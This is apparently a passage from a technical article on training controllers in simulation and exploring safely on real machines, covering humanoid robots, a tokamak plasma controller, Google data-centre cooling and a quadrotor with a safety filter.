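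A physical G1 robot performed several movements copied from people, including a dance of more than two minutes. The policies for these movements came from a larger training run on four graphics cards, so the 15 minutes in the title applies only to walking. The hardware results are demonstrations, with no success rate or count of falls reported.

Seo and colleagues say fast training matters because engineers must repeatedly correct the simulator and retrain the policy until it is reliable. The robot therefore runs several imperfect policies before a good one. These should all be far better than random, but faster training does not make running them any safer.

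### A tokamak with one network for 19 coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Physicists hope to generate power by fusing light nuclei in such a plasma. They often want its cross-section to be taller than it is wide because that shape keeps heat in better. The shape also makes the plasma unstable, so any drift up or down gets faster and faster.

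*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a chamber 1.5 m high. The AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained the controller together. It is a single neural network that replaced TCV's usual control system, which consists of several separately designed controllers and a program that estimates the plasma's shape. The network received 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 19 of coil currents, along with the desired shape and plasma current. From these it calculated a voltage for each of the 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

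In the most unstable plasma tested, the vertical drift grew at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, compared with 3.13 per second for the 1 m stick. At the plasma's rate, a deviation doubles about every half a millisecond, and the controller can send only five commands in that time.

Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's past experiments, but they doubted that the recordings were varied enough. Few or none covered plasma shapes that nobody had tried. A simulator could produce data for those shapes too. Their simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the balance of forces in the plasma, but did not model how heat moves through it.

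The researchers ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. Each run started from a plasma state reconstructed from a real experiment and lasted at most a second. The plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution varied from run to run, within ranges taken from TCV's data. The simulation also included measurement noise, delays and small errors in the voltages.

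### How the machine's limits entered the training

A simulated run ended early, with a large negative reward, if the plasma or the coils went beyond certain limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. In simulation, the learner could exceed these limits as many times as it took to learn to avoid them.

Degrave and colleagues used the same technique, which they called "learned-region avoidance", to keep the plasma away from conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly. Without it, the search for a high reward might have led the controller into those conditions, just as Ross and Bagnell found that such a search can lead to states where a learned model is too optimistic.

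A coil's power supply could get stuck at zero current if the requested voltage was too low when the current reversed direction. The researchers penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to use a higher voltage during reversals so that the current passed through zero quickly.

These limits influenced only the training. After training, nothing in the network prevented it from sending a command that would exceed them.

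### What happened in the tokamak

Every experiment began with TCV's conventional controller, which formed the plasma and held it steady. In the first demonstration, the network took over after 0.087 seconds. It raised the plasma current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma vertically, moved it 10 cm and then reduced the current for a safe shutdown. The typical error was 620 amperes in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, within the targets of 5,000 amperes and 2 cm.

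The network's weights did not change during the experiments. In training, the network specified a range of voltages for each coil, and the computer picked one at random so that the learner would explore. On TCV, the computer always used the middle of the range, so the coils did not receive random exploratory voltages.

Other networks produced a much taller plasma and several shapes that physicists were studying. One kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for 0.2 seconds, the full time planned. For each new configuration, the researchers mainly had to change the reward, whereas a conventional design would have needed new controllers.

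The paper presents selected demonstrations, so it does not give a failure rate. Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, sudden losses of control of the plasma. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system.

Later work extended the method to other tokamaks. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) mentions follow-up work for WEST in France and a demonstration on DIII-D in San Diego. For their own DIII-D controller, Sorokin and colleagues modelled the power supplies in detail so that the network learned to stay within their limits. They also switched off a random set of about 30% of the magnetic sensors in each simulated run, because sensors on a real tokamak often fail. During training, they switched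 the target plasma shape every quarter of a second to another of 120 shapes from past experiments.

Training took a million steps of a millisecond each, which is only 17 minutes of plasma. But no run lasted more than a second, so training took at least a thousand runs. A run ended early if the plasma's shape error grew by more than 8 cm, and training on a physical tokamak would have meant going through all those failures on the real machine.

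In simulation, the average shape error was 2.0 cm for an ordinary shape not in the training set and up to 5.2 cm for extreme shapes, where the power supplies were close to their voltage limit. Before the physical experiments, Sorokin and colleagues could test the network in a second, independently written simulator that connects to DIII-D's own control software. The network then controlled the coils of the real machine during two manoeuvres that changed the shape, but the evidence from these experiments is qualitative.

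### What the simulator leaves out

The difference between a simulator and the machine it represents is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many physical effects that simulators commonly omit or simplify. Robot limbs bend and vibrate under load, and gears have play. A battery's voltage drops when several motors pull at once, so a joint may be weakest in the middle of a fast movement. Parts wear and heat up. Contact is especially difficult to simulate because materials deform and friction depends on speed, while simulators often treat contact as a few points or stiff springs.

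*Physical AI* (2026) notes that domain randomisation helps when the simulator has the wrong value for a property, but helps much less when the simulator omits an effect altogether. Suppose, for example, that the simulated sticks vary widely in length but the motor always responds immediately. A learner rewarded for staying close to upright will find that very strong corrections work best. With k = 1,000 and d = 80, a steady push tilts the stick about a hundred times less than with k = 20, and the controller balances every simulated stick. On a real machine with a 20-millisecond delay, however, each correction arrives too late and the swings grow until the stick falls. The gentler controller, with k = 20 and d = 6, would tolerate a delay of 190 milliseconds.

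The simulated results would not have revealed the problem, because the strong controller scored better. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can succeed in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies", and that running such policies on hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it. If the simulated delay had varied from 0 to 20 milliseconds, as in *Booster Gym*, the strong controller would have dropped the stick in about one copy in eight, and those failures would have counted against it in training.

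The reward can be wrong too. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that gets credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, even though the part would not stay there in reality. Making the simulated physics more accurate may not correct this alone, because the learner is doing what earns the reward.

In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained a simulated G1 robot to protect itself when it fell, as people do by putting out their hands. In early experiments, they rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms. It learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. Simulated joints do not break, so nothing discouraged the motion unless the reward penalised it.

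The researchers saw the motion in simulation and changed the reward before any physical test. The new reward penalised contact forces, particularly on the head, torso and pelvis, as well as excessive torques and joints that hit their limits, but it did not specify how the robot should fall. The robot then learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spread the impact over several joints.

Degrave and colleagues had found that the same freedom can be useful. When they rewarded a network only for the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Designers had not specified the rounder plasma or the straight arms, but the rounder plasma was safer in reality as well as in simulation, while the straight arms seemed safe only in the simulator.

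### A softer gripper

Engineers can make the hardware tolerate some of the errors that remain. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (Hughes, 2026) reports a test of this with a robot that picked up objects. The policy trained in a simulator with a rigid gripper. On the real robot, it controlled either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way when it meets resistance.

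When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the robot with the rigid gripper made a safety stop in 53.3% of attempts. The compliant gripper reduced this to 16.7% and raised the share of successful lifts from 36.7% to 63.3%. These percentages are consistent with only 30 attempts per gripper, with 16 safety stops for the rigid gripper and 5 for the compliant one, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

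Compliance helps because a position error produces less force when stiffness is lower. If a gripper with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre is commanded to move 6 mm below the table's surface, it presses with 120 newtons. At 2 newtons per millimetre, it presses with 12. This works without the policy detecting the error or anyone predicting which error will occur.

### Falls that happen anyway

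Full-sized humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kg and can fall even with a good policy. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks for when a robot loses its balance. The first checks the robot's tilt and joint movements 50 times a second and predicts whether the robot has reached one of the states, described by Heim and colleagues, from which a fall is unavoidable. If so, the second network, trained to land the robot with as little damage as possible, takes over from the walking policy.

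To get training data, the team disturbed simulated robots until they fell, using methods including slips, trips, shoves, sensor errors and delays of up to 0.2 seconds. This produced 81,920 recordings, which would have been impossible to collect on real robots. The reward for the landing policy penalised impacts on the head and hands about a thousand times more heavily than those on the shins and shoulders. Training the policy took 280 hours of computing on graphics processors, because the impacts that matter make up only a small part of each fall.

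In simulation, the predictor gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning. It misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls, which at 50 checks a second would cause a false alarm about every half minute if the errors were evenly spread. Those states came from disturbed walks that ended in falls, so ordinary walking should be easier to classify. The predictor raised no false alarms in controlled push tests on a real G1.

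Meng and colleagues report that, in over 5,000 simulated falls, their system reduced peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4%, and made collisions with the head or hands very rare, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk as it fell. A better alternative to walking on is to let the motors simply resist movement, like shock absorbers, and the system's contact force was 59% lower than with that method. On the physical robot, the measured impact (force multiplied by time) was 22.1% lower than with the same method, which is a smaller improvement but also a different measurement. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it offers little protection on stairs, where a fall can do the most harm.

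In simulations by Shi and colleagues, a walking policy that had not been trained for falls caused higher contact forces when the robot fell than holding the joints in their starting position did. Their own policy reduced those forces, but the joints hit their limits somewhat harder. They also tested it on a real G1, which braced itself when a researcher pushed it over, but they did not measure the forces in that test.

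*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a single policy that tries to prevent a fall, softens the impact if it can't, and gets the robot up again. But any learned response needs working motors. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines learned falling with protective padding, and its tests included cutting the robot's power in the middle of a forward flip, after which only the padding could protect it.

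### A safety filter that trains the policy

A safety filter can be useful in a simulator, even though there is no machine to protect. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid to avoid obstacles without a filter running on the robot, because real-time filters need accurate estimates of where the robot and the obstacles are, and a humanoid's sensors are noisy.

The safety filter uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from danger, to limit the robot's speed towards an obstacle in proportion to the remaining distance. During simulated training, the filter corrects any command that would break this limit. The reward also includes a penalty that depends on how far the policy's command was from the corrected one, so the policy can learn to send safe commands in the first place.

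The researchers compared several versions on a simple task in which a simulated point had to reach a goal without hitting anything. They tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. These are the success rates:

| Used in training | With the filter at run time | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

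When the filter was removed, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had trained without one. The filter had corrected its mistakes without reducing its reward, so it had little incentive to learn to avoid obstacles. A learner that uses a safety filter on a physical machine may come to depend on it in the same way.

When the filter is off, most of the benefit comes from the penalty. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, or by about four points when random disturbances affected the movement. It also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

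On a real G1, the policy steered around obstacles even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. Another policy climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, where a robot trained without the method caught its feet. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that the robot can operate without a filter. In their own table, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a reason to keep it if possible. *BarrierFormer* (2026), which presents another safety method, built its own version of CBF-RL for comparison and left the filter on at run time.

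### An objection from 2017

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues questioned training in simulation in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), before most of these results. They accepted that starting in simulation would probably shorten training on the machine, but argued that it "does not eliminate the risk of catastrophic system misbehavior". Neural-network policies can fail after small changes between training and testing, and a simulator always differs at least slightly from the machine. They considered it an unsolved problem to guarantee that a policy trained in simulation would behave correctly.

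Later results have been better than this might suggest. Policies that had never controlled a physical machine have controlled an unstable plasma and made ten robots walk without any adjustment to the policies. Domain randomisation directly addresses the small changes that worried Fisac and colleagues, if engineers think to include them.

But the objection was that training in simulation cannot guarantee the real machine's safety, and the developers of these systems do not claim that it can. Published reports also mostly describe policies that worked. They seldom cover the earlier versions that exposed the simulator's errors when run on a robot, or any damage those runs caused.

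Fisac and colleagues noted that earlier experiments with learning machines had relied on external precautions, such as a safety net, an empty test track or the Stanford team's standby pilot. They thought these measures were too specific to each experiment, and that handing control to a pilot often causes accidents itself. A policy trained in simulation needs similar precautions on its first physical run, and they must be stronger where a failure would do more damage. A humanoid can be padded and repaired, but a tokamak that a single disruption could damage needs a protection system that works even if the policy is wrong.

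## Google's server-floor cooling: random exploration within narrow limits

The humanoids and the tokamak controller explored randomly in a simulator. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that explored randomly on the working cooling system of a large Google data centre, without training in a simulator or copying an expert. For three hours, it changed the fans and water valves at random within fixed limits, and then it took over the cooling.

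### Fans, valves and hot aisles

Servers in a data centre stand in rows, with cold and hot aisles alternating between them. The servers draw in air from a cold aisle and blow it out into a hot one. Air handlers take in the hot air, cool it with cold water and blow it back into the cold aisles. Chillers and cooling towers elsewhere on the site cool the water again.

The server floor in the experiment had many dozens of air handlers, each with an adjustable fan speed and water valve. The controller had to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between hot and cold aisles close to set targets. The pressure difference makes cool air flow through the servers, so their own fans work less. Overheating can slow the servers down or damage them, but colder air and faster fans use more power and water. The policy that uses the least is therefore to run close to the upper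 limits without exceeding them.

Each air handler already had its own hand-tuned feedback controller. It regulated the temperature of the air leaving that handler, because the temperature along the racks responds more slowly and depends on several handlers. The controllers worked independently, so some handlers could end up almost idle while others ran at full capacity. According to Lazic and colleagues, setting up cooling for a new server floor in the usual way takes weeks.

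### Three hours of random changes

The learner changed every fan and valve once per time step, which was 30 seconds, by the rule

new setting = old setting + v, kept between u_min and u_max

where v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. This is a random walk with two action bounds. The range from u_min to u_max keeps the plant away from settings that might cool the servers too little. The researchers based it on historical data, and they suggest that engineers without such data start with a narrow range and widen it gradually. The step limit Δ protects the fans and valves, because large changes may wear them out over time.

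*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) gives these limits only as symbols, without numbers, so other engineers cannot copy them or judge how cautious they were. In the reviews NIPS published, one reviewer complained that the symbols were undefined.

A random walk changes a setting only slightly at each step but can still move it far over time. After three hours, or 360 steps, a setting has typically moved about 11 times Δ from where it started, unless it reaches the edge of its range. If Δ were 2 percentage points of fan speed, that would be about 22 points, enough to measurably affect the temperature without any sudden change in fan speed.

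Using the results, the learner fitted a linear model of the server floor:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here x is the list of measured temperatures and pressures, u is the list of fan and valve settings, and d is the list of disturbances the controller cannot change, namely the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The A's, B's and C are tables of weights, and the square brackets give the time step. Like the Stanford helicopter's model, this one predicts what the plant will do next. It uses the last two and a half minutes of measurements and settings.

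At first, the model predicted that nothing would ever change, but the researchers had built in some knowledge of the building. The temperature at each point in a cold aisle could depend on at most the six nearest air handlers, and places with the same layout shared the same weights. Every half minute therefore provided many examples of the same relation, which helps explain why three hours were enough.

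### Planning ahead and using only the first command

After exploring, the learner controlled the plant by model-predictive control, which repeats the following steps:

1. Read the latest measurements.
2. Use the model to predict what a sequence of future commands would do over a short period.
3. Adjust the sequence until its predicted cost is as low as possible.
4. Send the first command to the plant and discard the rest.
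5. Return to step 1 at the next time step.

The cost in step 3 adds up terms of two kinds over all the air handlers and time steps:

q × (measurement − target)² + r × (setting − u_min)²

The first kind penalises temperatures and pressures that miss their targets, and the second penalises the use of fans and water. The numbers q and r set the relative importance of the two kinds. The optimiser had to choose about 1,200 settings within the 30 seconds, keeping to the same ranges and step limits as the random walk.

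Because it discards the rest of the sequence, the method can work with a crude model. If a fan cools the aisle less than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the temperature the sensors measured, so the error doesn't build up from one plan to the next. The optimiser also assumes that the servers' load will stay constant, but if the load suddenly rises, the next plan again starts from the measured temperature.

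### Why ordinary records contain so little information

Lazic and colleagues also tested whether the exploration had been necessary. They trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version run the cooling for about a day. These are the average costs of fan power and water, in arbitrary units, at times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

| Training data | Average cost |
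|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of following the best plan so far | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration, yet the resulting controller cost 7% more to run and missed its targets more often. The existing controllers had kept the air leaving each handler a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. If the difference was always 5 degrees, a model that predicts "water temperature plus 5" would fit the records perfectly without using the fan or valve settings, and it would predict that closing the valve has no effect.

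In the third test, the learner followed its current model's best plan from the start, without any random changes. Its settings varied more than those in the old records, but it never varied them to learn their effects. The incoming water was warmer during this test, which makes cooling harder, but this version still cost the most at every combination of water temperature and server load that the researchers compared.

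A saving of 7% over a controller trained on ordinary records is fairly modest, and it comes from tests lasting about a day each. An operator who wanted no random behaviour on the server floor could have started with a controller trained on those records and accepted a somewhat higher bill.

The lack of variety in the records caused more trouble in other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by Google, its AI company DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane. The companies wanted neural networks to predict how much energy a building's cooling plant would use after each possible command. The plant's existing controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in the records. The networks often predicted energy use well without using the commands at all.

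The engineers found this fault by changing one command at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and checking whether the prediction changed as experts expected. The usual test, prediction error on recorded data, could not reveal it. Selecting the networks' inputs more carefully helped. The engineers also stopped training on the old controller's records and used only data from periods when the learner was in control, though they had only about a tenth as much of it.

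More recent work suggests that knowledge of physics can partly replace exploration. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a policy to control fans and valves using only records from conventional controllers. Their model specifies which sensors and air handlers can affect each other, and its predictions forwards and backwards in time must be consistent. The method also penalises policies that stray too far from the data. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a commercial data centre, the policy saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking a safety or operating limit.

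### How the new controller compared with the old one

Lazic and colleagues compared a day of model-predictive control with a week of the existing controllers, using the same targets for both. The average cost by their formula was 18% lower with model-predictive control, at 116.7 compared with 142.2. But the existing controllers had the lower cost, at 95.3 compared with 106.4, when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

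The formula squares each setting, but real bills are not calculated that way. The saving in money was 6%, or about 9% for the version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. The researchers say they would need longer experiments to measure the savings precisely.

The evidence on safety is less detailed. The paper describes the exploration as safe and mentions no damage, but does not report how often any temperature exceeded its limit during the three hours. One NIPS reviewer asked whether the team had monitored temperatures at critical points or only limited the size of the steps. The published paper describes only the limits on the commands.

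### When action bounds are enough

A simple calculation shows why such limits can protect a server floor. Let x be the number of degrees by which an aisle is warmer than normal, and suppose that

x[t+1] = 0.9 × x[t] + 0.02 × u[t]

where u is the number of percentage points by which the fan is slower than normal. The 0.9 means that a tenth of any excess heat disappears at each step without any action by the controller. If u cannot exceed 10, the fan can add at most 0.2 degrees per step. The temperature stops rising when the loss of 0.1 × x equals this gain, which happens at 2 degrees. No sequence of commands, however foolish, can push an aisle that starts at its normal temperature above that.

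The general limit for a plant of this kind is

largest deviation = b × U / (1 − a)

where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step, b is the effect of one unit of command, and U is the bound on the command. An engineer who can tolerate only 1 degree can halve U.

If the 0.9 becomes 1.1, deviations grow by a tenth at each step. The same command of 10 then raises the temperature by 2 degrees within 8 steps, by 11 degrees after 20 and by 88 after 40. Halving the bound delays the 2-degree rise to the 12th step. With no command at all, a deviation of 0.1 degrees still grows to 2 degrees in 16 minutes. The right commands, sent in time, may control such a plant, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee any limit on the temperature. The balanced stick and the tall plasmas in a tokamak are plants of this kind.

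Even on a stable plant, the engineer must know how much heat the servers can add before using the formula. If they can add a further 0.1 degrees per step, the largest deviation rises from 2 to 3 degrees. The engineer also needs values for a and b, which are part of what the learner is trying to find out. Historical data can be used instead, because settings that the plant has used for months without overheating are probably safe.

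The past use of individual settings is weaker evidence of safety when those settings are combined in a new way. Each fan may have run slowly at some time, but they may never have all run slowly at once. Once independent random walks have spread out over their ranges, the chance that all six handlers near a given rack are in the lowest tenth of their ranges at the same moment is roughly one in a million. A learner that tried out plans instead of random steps could choose such a combination.

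The plant also responds slowly. In the example, a fan at its worst permitted setting warms the aisle by less than 0.4 degrees in the first minute, so an operator or an automatic alarm has time to react.

### Actions that are safe under every plausible model

Some of the same Google researchers had already worked out a more careful way to set the limits. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, calculate them from what the learner has found out so far. Their method needs one action that is known to be safe if the controller keeps repeating it. In a data centre, this means running the fans and water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. The method then works as follows:

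1. Fit a linear model to the data so far, and calculate how far the true model could plausibly be from it.
2. Draw a small region of actions around the safe one.
3. Search for the worst case, which is the combination of a plausible model and a sequence of actions from the region that would make the plant hottest.
4. If even the worst case stays within the temperature limit, try a region twice as large. Once a region fails, find the largest one that passes.
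5. Explore freely inside that region, then use the new data to go back to step 1.

As the model improves, fewer bad cases remain plausible and the region can grow.

Step 3 considers whole sequences because checking one step at a time is not enough. Lu and colleagues give an example that amounts to

next reading = 0.5 × current reading + previous command

with a safety limit of 1. Suppose the current reading is 0.5 and the previous command was 0. A command of 1 looks harmless, because the next reading is only 0.25. But the reading after that is 1.125 whatever the controller does, since the command has already taken effect. The system is stable, so a tighter bound would have prevented this. If commands cannot exceed 0.5, no sequence takes the reading above 1.

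For a plant with many measurements, the number a corresponds to the spectral radius of the table A, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the spectral radius is below 1, the effect of the starting state dies away. If it is above 1, the state can grow without limit. Lu and colleagues assume it is below 1. In their simulated air handler, based on one at Google, it was 0.90.

In the simulation, when the model's relative error was more than about 2%, the safe region shrank to nothing, leaving only the known safe action. In a second test, a learner that explored in up to 14 separate safe regions came closer to the true model than one confined to a single region. It used 20,000 examples, which a single air handler would need almost a week to collect, while sixty similar handlers exploring at once could collect them in under three hours.

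The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The search in step 3 can miss the worst case, and the experiments tested only whether the average predicted temperature stayed within its limit, ignoring random variation. Lazic and colleagues do not mention using this method in the data centre, where they relied on the simpler fixed limits.

### Checks on every command

At about the same time, another Google team was using learning to run the chillers and cooling towers. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system began in 2016 by making recommendations, which operators had to carry out by hand. The operators found this too much work, so Google let the system send commands directly.

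Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive data from thousands of sensors and predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards any action whose effects it can't predict with enough certainty. It checks the best remaining action against a list of safety constraints, and the data centre's own control system checks it again before carrying it out.

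Google also monitors the plant continuously and keeps the cloud in constant communication with the site. If the learned controller breaks a constraint, it automatically and smoothly hands over to a neutral state. The ordinary rules remain available as a backup, and operators can take control at any time. This fallback works because the ordinary rules can run the plant from almost any state the learned controller is likely to leave it in.

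Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the savings. The improvement in energy efficiency over the historical baseline still rose from 12% to around 30% in nine months. They do not say how often the system handed control back.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) will not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is more than predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues say that their own reinforcement learning algorithm, which they describe in detail, is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

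That algorithm deliberately explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, by choosing at random among actions that looked promising, with a preference for those with more uncertain outcomes. Each action had to satisfy 59 constraints on the commands. In one building, for example, the chilled water setting had to be between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, a limit that reduces wear.

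The algorithm also rejected any action it predicted would break one of 24 constraints on the measurements. Ten networks made each prediction, and the more their predictions differed, the larger the safety margin had to be. If no action passed all the tests, the ordinary controller took over, and a person had to flip a switch before the learner could resume.

For three months, the learner and the ordinary controller ran each plant on alternate days. The learner used 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the measurement constraints about as well. Sometimes the constraints were too strict for either controller to meet, and the engineers had to relax them.

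### Imitation followed by correction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combine offline training with a safety filter in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*. They tested their method, Safari, on simulated data centres with a 32 °C temperature limit, above which servers may shut down. A learner that started from random behaviour, with only a penalty to discourage overheating, broke the limit more than 1,000 times in 50 days, sometimes by over 15 degrees.

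Behaviour cloning from a conventional controller prevented overheating for the first three days. On the fourth day, the learner's exploration began to push the temperature past the limit. Safari therefore also predicts the temperature each command would produce and, if it is too high, changes the command just enough to bring the temperature back within the limit.

The prediction uses a law of physics. In a steady state, the air warms by an amount proportional to the servers' heat divided by the airflow. If air enters at 20 °C and warms by 8 degrees at full airflow, halving the airflow would warm it by 16 degrees, to 36 °C. Raising the airflow to two-thirds would lower that to 32 °C. The engineers need only records of safe operation to fit the law's one unknown constant, and the law still applies at temperatures outside those records. A neural network trained on the same records predicted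 unsafe temperatures badly.

A version that also took gradual warming into account broke the limit only five times in 50 days, usually by less than a degree. In a test with a real data centre's workload, violations fell from 3,446 with penalties alone to 18 with a more cautious version, which still used 26% less power than the conventional controller. The remaining violations show that a filter can fail when its predictions are wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard.

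### From simulation to daily operation

Recent projects on learned cooling are more cautious than earlier ones about the first commands they send to a real plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator for liquid-cooled data centres, includes a plan for moving from simulation to production. The policy would first control a small physical test system. It would then run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where a computer records the policy's commands, without carrying them out, beside those of the existing controller. Finally, the policy would control a less critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can expose an absurd command without risk, but not how the plant would have responded to it.

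*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses a year of measurements from the supercomputer Frontier to propose small adjustments that operators can check one by one. It argues that operators would be reluctant to trust such a machine to an optimiser whose workings they can't see.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. Lazic and colleagues' three hours of random commands therefore remain an unusually direct test.

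## A quadrotor that started with a useless controller and a safety override

Fixed limits on the fans and valves could protect a server floor because its temperature settles whatever the learner does within those limits, but fixed limits on its motors could not protect a quadrotor. If the motors stop, the quadrotor falls, so the smallest possible command is among the most dangerous. Whether a command is safe depends on the quadrotor's height and speed at that moment.

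Fisac and colleagues built a safety filter and tested it on a real quadrotor whose learning controller started untrained. For the filter, they calculated in advance the combinations of height and speed from which the aircraft could still avoid a crash. The learner could send any command within that region, and the filter took over at the edge.

### From free fall to flight in a minute

The learner controlled only vertical flight. A separate on-board controller kept the aircraft level, and a motion-capture system measured its position. The quadrotor had to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while following a target height that switched abruptly between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

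Like the balanced stick's controller, this one multiplied measurements by weights and added up the results. The measurements included the height error and the vertical speed, with separate weights for going up and going down. A policy gradient algorithm adjusted the weights during flight, using recent flight data to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the reward. All the weights started at zero, so the first command was for no thrust, and the quadrotor, which began in mid-air, went into free fall.

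When the quadrotor reached the edge of the safe region, the filter commanded full thrust. The quadrotor slowed down and hovered a little above the floor. For the next few seconds, control switched rapidly between the filter and the learner. Whenever the thrust pushed the aircraft back into the safe region, the learner regained control and usually let it drop again.

After about 40 seconds, the learner could climb towards the reference. It then kept control for longer stretches, which sped up learning. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the reference, and the filter intervened only during the steep descents to 0.1 m. The learner had started from free fall and found usable feedback gains without the quadrotor ever hitting the floor. The demonstration used one aircraft moving in one dimension, so it does not provide a failure rate.

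### Where the override has to begin

An aircraft that is falling at speed v, and can accelerate upwards at a net rate a after overcoming gravity, needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. Suppose that full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s². At a falling speed of 2 m/s, the aircraft needs 0.4 m. If it is only 0.3 m above the floor, it has not crashed yet, but no command can save it.

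Fisac and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that isn't itself a failure, which here means any height between the floor and the ceiling. The safe set is smaller, containing only the states from which some way of flying can keep the aircraft in the constraint set forever. The spaceship in Heim and colleagues' example, still flying but too low to recover, is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

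The calculation also has to allow for errors in the model. To measure the motors' response, the researchers put the quadrotor on a scale and recorded how much lighter it became at different levels of thrust. A ground test misses some of the forces in flight, so they assumed that an unknown disturbance could change the vertical acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s² either way. In the example, full thrust might then give an upward acceleration of only 3.5 m/s², and an aircraft falling at speed v has to stay above a height of v²/7.

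In free fall from 1.5 m, the aircraft reaches this limit after 0.28 seconds, at a height of 1.1 m and a speed of 2.8 m/s. Under the worst possible disturbance, full thrust stops the aircraft just as it reaches the floor. If the engineers had assumed no disturbance, the override would not have taken over until the aircraft was at 0.99 m and falling at 3.2 m/s. Under the same worst disturbance, the aircraft would then have hit the floor at 1.7 m/s.

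The disturbance is usually milder than the worst case, so the aircraft slows down faster than the calculation assumed and is back inside the safe set within a moment. The learner then regains control, and if it still commands no thrust, the aircraft soon returns to the edge of the set. This cycle explains the rapid switching in the experiment.

### A game against the worst disturbance

The stopping distance is enough to find the safe set of an aircraft that moves only up and down. For other machines, Fisac and colleagues treat safety as a game between two players. One player chooses the commands and tries to keep the machine from failing, while the other chooses the disturbance, within the assumed bound, and tries to make it fail.

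The value of the game, V(x), is the smallest distance from failure that the machine will ever reach from state x if both players make the best possible choices. For a quadrotor falling towards the floor, it is the height minus v²/7. If V(x) is zero or more, the machine can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does within its bound, so these states make up the safe set. The filter follows a simple rule:

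command = the learner's command if V(x) > 0, otherwise the safe command

The safe command is the one that does most to increase V when the disturbance is at its worst. In the example, it is full thrust near the floor and no thrust near the ceiling. The computer calculates V in advance at grid points and stores the results in a table, so the filter only has to look up a number during flight.

The guarantee requires the assumed bound to be correct only along the edge of the safe set, which the machine must cross to leave, or along some contour further in. One such contour is all the states from which the aircraft can just stop 20 cm above the floor. If the bound holds there, the safe command can keep the aircraft from crossing the contour even if the model is badly wrong below it. But the filter must then act at that contour instead of waiting for the edge, and the table doesn't show that it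 needs to act early.

### A fan that the model left out

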